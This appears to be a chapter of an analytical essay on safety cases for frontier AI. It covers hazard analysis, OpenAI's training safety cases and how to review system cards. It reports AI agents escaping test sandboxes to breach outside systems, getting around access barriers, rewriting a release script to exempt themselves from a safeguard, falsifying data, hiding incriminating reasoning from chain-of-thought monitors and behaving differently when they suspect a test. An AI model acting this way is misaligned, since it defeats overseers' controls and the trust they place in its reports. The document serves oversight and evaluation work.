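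Several steps of a through-life analysis might have prevented the breaches or limited the damage. This is an inference from published accounts, not a finding by METR or either company.

Someone who analysed a test of hacking skill as a use of the system would probably have listed an attack on an outside computer as a hazard.

The agents must not be able to reach outside computers, and somebody has to confirm this before each test. This check seems more likely to have caught Anthropic's problem than OpenAI's, because a wrong setting is easier to find than a flaw that only a determined attacker would discover.

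**Monitoring with someone ready to respond**

OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay is weak evidence because the system's designers already knew about the attack. A real incident in September is a better test. A model in training got around network restrictions and reached the internet. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

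If Anthropic had noticed its first breach in April and told other developers, OpenAI could have re-examined its own tests before July. A review trigger such as "another company has a similar accident" works only if companies notice their accidents and disclose them.

OpenAI did reopen its safety work on another model that summer, one built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, employees saw failures that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations, and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

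The breaches also bear on a disagreement between Feakins et al. and Hilton et al. Feakins et al. dislike the idea of a separate pretraining safety case because the stages of development affect one another. But before running a hacking test, a team is much more likely to finish a short case for that test than one covering the model's whole life. Separate cases can work if they share one hazard log, so that whoever decides on release also learns what happened in testing.

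### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned run of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company wanted to validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before starting that run.

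On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which the company called "an aspirational north star". The table compares its guidelines, as thezvi and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describe them, with what engineers ask for.

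| Engineers ask for | OpenAI's guidelines | What an engineer would still ask |
|---|---|---|
| An analysis that starts before design | Documentation before a reinforcement-learning run continues | Who analysed earlier choices, such as the training data? |
| A systematic search for hazards | Pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain why | How would the company find a hazard that nobody imagined? |
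| Safety requirements derived from the hazards | Reviews of training data, stronger isolation, live monitoring, tamper-proof records | Which hazard does each safeguard control? |
| A named owner for each risk | Approval by the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist | Who is responsible for a particular hazard after approval? |
| Triggers for reopening the analysis | Escalation, root-cause investigations and postmortems after misalignment incidents | Does an attempt count if a safeguard blocked it? |
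| Coverage until retirement | Reinforcement learning only | Who covers internal use, release and retirement? |

Earlier frontier safety cases covered deployment. OpenAI's proposal omits deployment but covers part of the period they neglected. It also describes its guidelines as "best practices", but the objective of a safety case has to be an outcome.

thezvi considers the full list far better than current practice but doubts that it would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would count an attempt as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard stopped it. A safety engineer would probably agree, since a blocked attempt shows that everything now depends on the block. He would also give board members and technical staff a veto, so that approval doesn't rest with one level of management.

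OpenAI acknowledges that new abilities emerging at each level of capability make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Some people trained in assurance share this doubt. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a doctoral student among York's safety-assurance researchers, accepts the through-life principle. But Long argues that it isn't clear how to use engineers' methods on advanced AI, or whether they work, because applying them raises unsolved scientific questions about how such systems behave.

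OpenAI extended its process in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases, trains frontier models without live internet access, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. This answers much of the question in the table's last row, though retirement is not one of the three stages.

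The company also signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, a question close to the one Hilton and colleagues had left open. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

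On 30 November OpenAI went further and proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, which is closer to the engineers' starting point. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company suggested setting common thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity could be a useful trigger for a new analysis, but it stays the same when an engineer gives an existing model access to a bank account, so developers would need other triggers for changes like that.

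### When the model changes faster than the safety case

A developer could object that a full safety case takes months and that its model will have changed by then. Apollo's assessment will take six people four months. OpenAI had planned to follow GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks.

One answer is to release models more slowly. David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises an essay in which he argued that rushing from launch to launch leaves the company too little room for care. OpenAI says its new requirements slow releases.

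The other answer is to make updates easier. Open Health Technology Foundation's *SAFETY.md* offers templates for keeping clinical safety documents next to the code they cover. At the payroll company, a reviewer could then refuse any change to the payment code without an updated safety document. Researchers have also worked on generating safety cases automatically. Sivakumar (2024) did this for self-driving vehicles in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*. A program can insert the latest test results into an argument, but a person still has to judge whether those tests support the claim.

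The payroll company could combine these ideas by recording what each piece of evidence depends on. When something changes, a program marks the affected evidence as expired:

| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that remains valid |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new model | The estimated rate of wrong payments; the red team's results | The daily check that the agent's permissions are correct |
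| The agent gets a new tool | The test of the network block | The test of whether the monitors detect wrong payments |
| The company adds a new bank | The tests with a simulated bank | The test of the network block |
| A new engineer takes over the night shift | The time it takes someone to read an alarm | Tests of automatic controls |

The company then has to renew only the expired evidence. This works best when the argument relies on barriers outside the model, such as permissions and network blocks, because replacing the model doesn't change them. But a more capable model may get around a barrier that stopped the old one, so testers should attack the barriers again with each new version. OpenAI does something similar by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from its research systems.

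If evidence has expired and the company wants to release anyway, the risk owner can accept the risk for a fixed period. The company should count how often this happens. If she accepts the risk for every release, the safety case no longer affects release decisions, even though someone updates it every week.

The company updates the analysis for the last time when it retires the agent. It has to cancel the agent's account, because an outsider who obtained the password could still use it to release changes. It also has to delete any bank details from the agent's records and find out which customers are still running code that the agent wrote. The company should keep the hazard log, because the next agent will deal with the same slow banks.

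## Judging a developer's published safety documents

Few people outside an AI company will see its hazard log. Outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes, usually a *framework* (its general policy on severe risks) and a *system card* (a report on one model, published at release). System cards are long. Anthropic's card for one incremental update ran to 244 pages, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*. Most of those pages report test results, so a reader can easily finish a card without noticing that a step of the risk analysis is missing.

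### Seven questions

A reviewer can ask one question for each step of the analysis. Some of the good answers below are ones the payroll company could give about its coding agent.

| Question | A good answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which system is this, and what is it for? | "Version 5 of the model, with no outside network, editing and releasing payroll software" | "Our most capable model" |
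| 2. What should not happen? | "The system sends payments that differ from customers' orders" | "Misaligned behaviour" |
| 3. How did the developer look for hazards? | A named method, who took part and what they left out | "We consulted experts" |
| 4. Which hazard does each test concern? | At least one test for every hazard, or the words "not tested" | Scores on a dozen benchmarks |
| 5. How much risk is acceptable, and who decided? | A limit that someone set before the tests, with reasons | "Safer than our last model" |
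| 6. Why do the results support the conclusion? | Each step of the argument, with the best reasons to doubt it and a reply to them | "We found no critical failures, so the risk is low" |
| 7. Who accepts the remaining risk, and until when? | A named post, a date, and the changes that would reopen the analysis | The date of publication |

A developer whose document lacks an answer may still have done the work, and either published it in another document or kept it private. The reviewer should write "not found", search the developer's other documents, and then ask the developer. "We did this, we can't publish it because it would help attackers, and the UK's AI Security Institute has read it" is an acceptable reply. A developer that can't say even that much probably hasn't done the work.

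### What the system is and what could go wrong

Two documents from September 2026 illustrate how the questions apply. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra makes seven claims on a single page, and the much longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the same claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers a wide range of tests but refers readers to a separate report for the overall risk of misalignment.

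OpenAI describes its controls on Astra both inside the company and after release. The internal controls matter because the attack on Hugging Face came from a test. Astra had to pass alignment evaluations before employees could use it as a coding agent, and at first only some could. Monitors cover all internal use in which the model has tools, and they can page a person who can stop the work.

The answer became less clear on 29 September, when OpenAI added an appendix on "dots". These are always-on agents, powered by Astra, which OpenAI describes as "built to handle everything". That description doesn't define an operational design domain, which is supposed to exclude some uses or conditions. A reviewer should ask which of the tests from early September still apply to an agent that runs all day.

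Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model with two sets of safeguards, and specifies in each section which version Anthropic tested. Without this information, a reader couldn't tell whether a bad result showed a dangerous ability or a failed safeguard.

For hazards, the best part of OpenAI's card is a set of simulated office tasks. OpenAI counted seven kinds of bad outcome separately, including unauthorised transactions, data leaks and destructive actions. It ran the tasks with and without a "confirmation policy", instructions that tell the agent when to stop and ask the user. With the policy, Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The policy therefore seems to help with one hazard and not the other. A single overall score, which went from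 3.4% to 3.0%, would have hidden this. (OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, so these are not the rates to expect in ordinary use.)

OpenAI doesn't explain in its overview how it looked for hazards. Several of the tests in the card started from something that had already gone wrong. OpenAI built one set from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and another after the Hugging Face attack. Learning from accidents is good practice in any industry, but it would not have helped the payroll company foresee the first double payment.

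### Several tests of one hazard

A reviewer with limited time can pick one hazard and follow it through the documents. After the events of 2026, an obvious choice is an agent attacking computers or getting around barriers that are outside its task. OpenAI's card contains at least four results on this:

| Test | Who ran it | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard hacking tasks, with an easier target planted outside the task | OpenAI | No attacks on the planted target |
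| Office tasks in which the agent meets a barrier, such as "access denied" | OpenAI | Tried to get around it in 19% of runs |
| Simulated hacking tests in which internet access seems to have been left on by accident | AI Security Institute | Malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs |
| The same tests, with instructions that more clearly rule out the internet | AI Security Institute | Malicious actions in 2 of 500 runs |

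Astra's result is a large improvement on that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs. But in the institute's simulation, Astra went out of bounds in about one run in eight when nobody had told it whether it could use the internet. It wrote malicious code for other people's software projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. The first row alone therefore doesn't show that OpenAI had solved the problem.

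OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the institute's findings, and for warning that its own result of zero covers only two planted services. But in the overview, where many readers will stop, it reports only that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

The institute's result is also open to doubt, because Astra often suspected that the environment was fake, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. A model that attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation would be much less dangerous. But the institute points out that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do.

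### When one claim undermines another

One of the seven claims in OpenAI's overview is that Astra is better aligned than Sol. As part of the evidence, OpenAI simulated how both models would continue 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

The monitor judged misbehaviour by reading each model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes down as it works. But the overview also claims that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so some of the drop from 73 to 34 could come from Astra revealing less rather than behaving better. In a safety case, the claim about incriminating information would be a defeater for the claim that Astra behaves better, and the developer would have to answer it.

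They would have a partial answer. OpenAI finds that monitors can often recognise very destructive actions without reading the reasoning, and several of the serious cases it describes are conspicuous. In one, a safeguard allowed releases only from the main version of the code, and Astra rewrote the release script to make an exception for itself. The payroll company would want to know about that case, however rare it is. At the rate in the simulation, a company that ran a million such tasks would get more than 600 serious flags.

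OpenAI also checked whether Astra behaved better because it recognised the simulation. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed signs of recognising the simulation, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags.

### Thresholds that compare and thresholds that move

Five of the seven claims in OpenAI's overview mainly compare Astra with Sol. Comparisons help a customer choose between two models, but they don't show that either is safe enough. For example, the security company Gray Swan tested both models on attacks hidden in material that an agent reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. An engineer would ask how high that chance would have had to be to stop the release.

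The overview does include one real threshold. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its framework, and strengthened its safeguards as a result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* would still ask for a maximum acceptable risk. The paper's grades measure what a company promises in its framework, so a reviewer also needs the system card to find out what the company did.

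One of Anthropic's thresholds for Opus 5.5 is unusually concrete. The company asks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own development, and reports that its internal measures do not show one. Outsiders can't check the measurements, but they know what result would meet the threshold.

The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is less clear. Anthropic says a model crosses it if it can functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of such weapons. thezvi reports that under an earlier version of the company's policy, a model only had to be able to significantly help attackers, which is easier to meet. He objects that a model could lower several of the many barriers attackers face without replacing a leading virologist. He also complains that Anthropic called the change a clarification in one of its system cards but a revision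 in the policy itself.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that rare expertise is the limiting factor. That may be right, but it is a claim about how people make weapons, and no test of the model can establish it. When a threshold changes, a reviewer should compare the old and new wording and ask whether the current model would have crossed the old threshold.

Test results can also leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds on harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people. That is a fair description, but a safety-case reviewer would want to know what precautions follow from an inconclusive result.

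As tests become too easy for models, companies depend more on judgement. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complains that models have saturated Anthropic's autonomy tests, leaving the company "going on vibes". Expert judgement is legitimate evidence, but the company should label it as judgement and name the people who made it.

### Where Anthropic now puts its argument

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to its policy page, version 3.0 is built partly on *Risk Reports*, which set out the company's argument about the danger from its models as a group. A section of the system card for Fable 5.1 then updates the "claims and core argument". Reviewers who read only a system card might wrongly conclude that Anthropic has no argument, because the argument is in the latest Risk Report.

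Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) organises its argument about misalignment under eight numbered claims, much as a safety case would. One claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Many developers leave this claim unstated. A reviewer should read the support for it early, because tests of known dangers can't show that the list of dangers is complete. The report also describes limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. An engineer would treat each limitation as a defeater, meaning a reason the argument might fail.

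Anthropic considers the harm from unknown misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", so its argument depends mostly on the claim that such misalignment is "very unlikely" to exist. Four smaller claims support that one. Each concludes only that the misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", on grounds such as experience with earlier models and the results of alignment tests.

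Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong conclusion if they are independent, but these four may not be. If models can hide misalignment from tests, then the tests of the current model are unreliable, and so is the company's good experience with earlier models, which it tested in similar ways. A reviewer should ask what single mistake would undermine more than one of the four reasons.

Anthropic also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude may catch errors, but because it is the model family being assessed, its review is not independent evidence that the system is safe.

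### When conclusions expire

Developers often argue that a new model is safe because it is no more dangerous than an older one. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared the model with Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing "very low" alignment risk. By 1 September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents in hacking tests had made the company less certain.

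Anthropic publicly raised its risk estimate after an accident, which is what a hazard log is for. But a comparison between models is only as reliable as the assessment behind it, so when that assessment changes, the company has to go back to every model it compared. A reviewer could check the August report's section on other models to see whether Anthropic did this. Small differences can also accumulate. If each of five models is only "modestly" more capable than the one before, the fifth may be much more capable than the one that people tested thoroughly.

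OpenAI's change log for the Astra card is another good example of keeping a document current. Its dated entries include a correction to health scores that OpenAI had measured with the wrong settings. On 9 September, OpenAI explained more fully that finding no failures in a test does not prove the model reliable. The card's opening summary now points readers to these limitations, but the separate overview makes the same claim without doing so. A reviewer should therefore quote the card, with its date, rather than the overview.

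In the overview, OpenAI doesn't say who accepted the remaining risk or when the next review will be. The answers may exist elsewhere, since OpenAI's later training guidelines specify who should approve a run. Customers could reasonably ask the company to publish the job titles of the people who accepted the risk beside its launch claims.

### What the law asks for

Anthropic describes how it meets its legal duties in a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework*. According to Anthropic, the framework covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It documents the company's procedures for assessing and reducing systemic risks, including its use of outside evaluators.

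A reviewer can use a compliance framework to work out where to look for a hazard analysis, but the framework's existence doesn't prove that the company did one. The EU code doesn't define "state of the art," so a developer could argue that workshops and capability tests qualify because leading AI companies use them. A regulator could reply that aviation and nuclear power have better methods for finding hazards. If regulators accept the developer's argument, a company could comply without doing anything like STPA or HAZOP.

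### Paperwork, secrecy and access

The most obvious objection to a list of questions is that companies will learn to answer it. Engineers have seen this happen with safety cases, which can turn into "paper safety", documentation that doesn't make the system safer. A team could fill in all seven rows in an afternoon with an assistant like Claude. A reviewer who follows one hazard through the documents is harder to fool, because the test, the limit and the control all have to concern that hazard. Even so, a careful company could score worse than a careless one whose documents are better written.

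Another objection is that some secrecy is justified. A developer shouldn't publish which step of making a weapon its model helps with most, and if it publishes its test questions, future models may learn them. Anthropic withholds parts of its August report and describes the scope of the redactions in a separate section. But these reasons don't justify withholding everything, because an attacker gains very little from learning that a company has a limit on wrong payments or that its head of operations signed the release.

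Some people would argue that outsiders need access to the model more than they need better documents. The Astra card supports this view. The model attacked none of the targets OpenAI planted, but a government institute running its own test found malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs. Without that test, outsiders could not have learned of those actions from any document.

Access has to last long enough to be useful, though. Apollo Research had three days with a nearly final version of Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo doesn't think that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests are substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because it had little time and because, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half of the samples that it might be in a test.

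Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as outside testers. Before giving Anthropic credit for this, a reviewer should find out how long the testers had, which version they tested, whether they chose the tests themselves, and whether they could publish a result that Anthropic didn't like.
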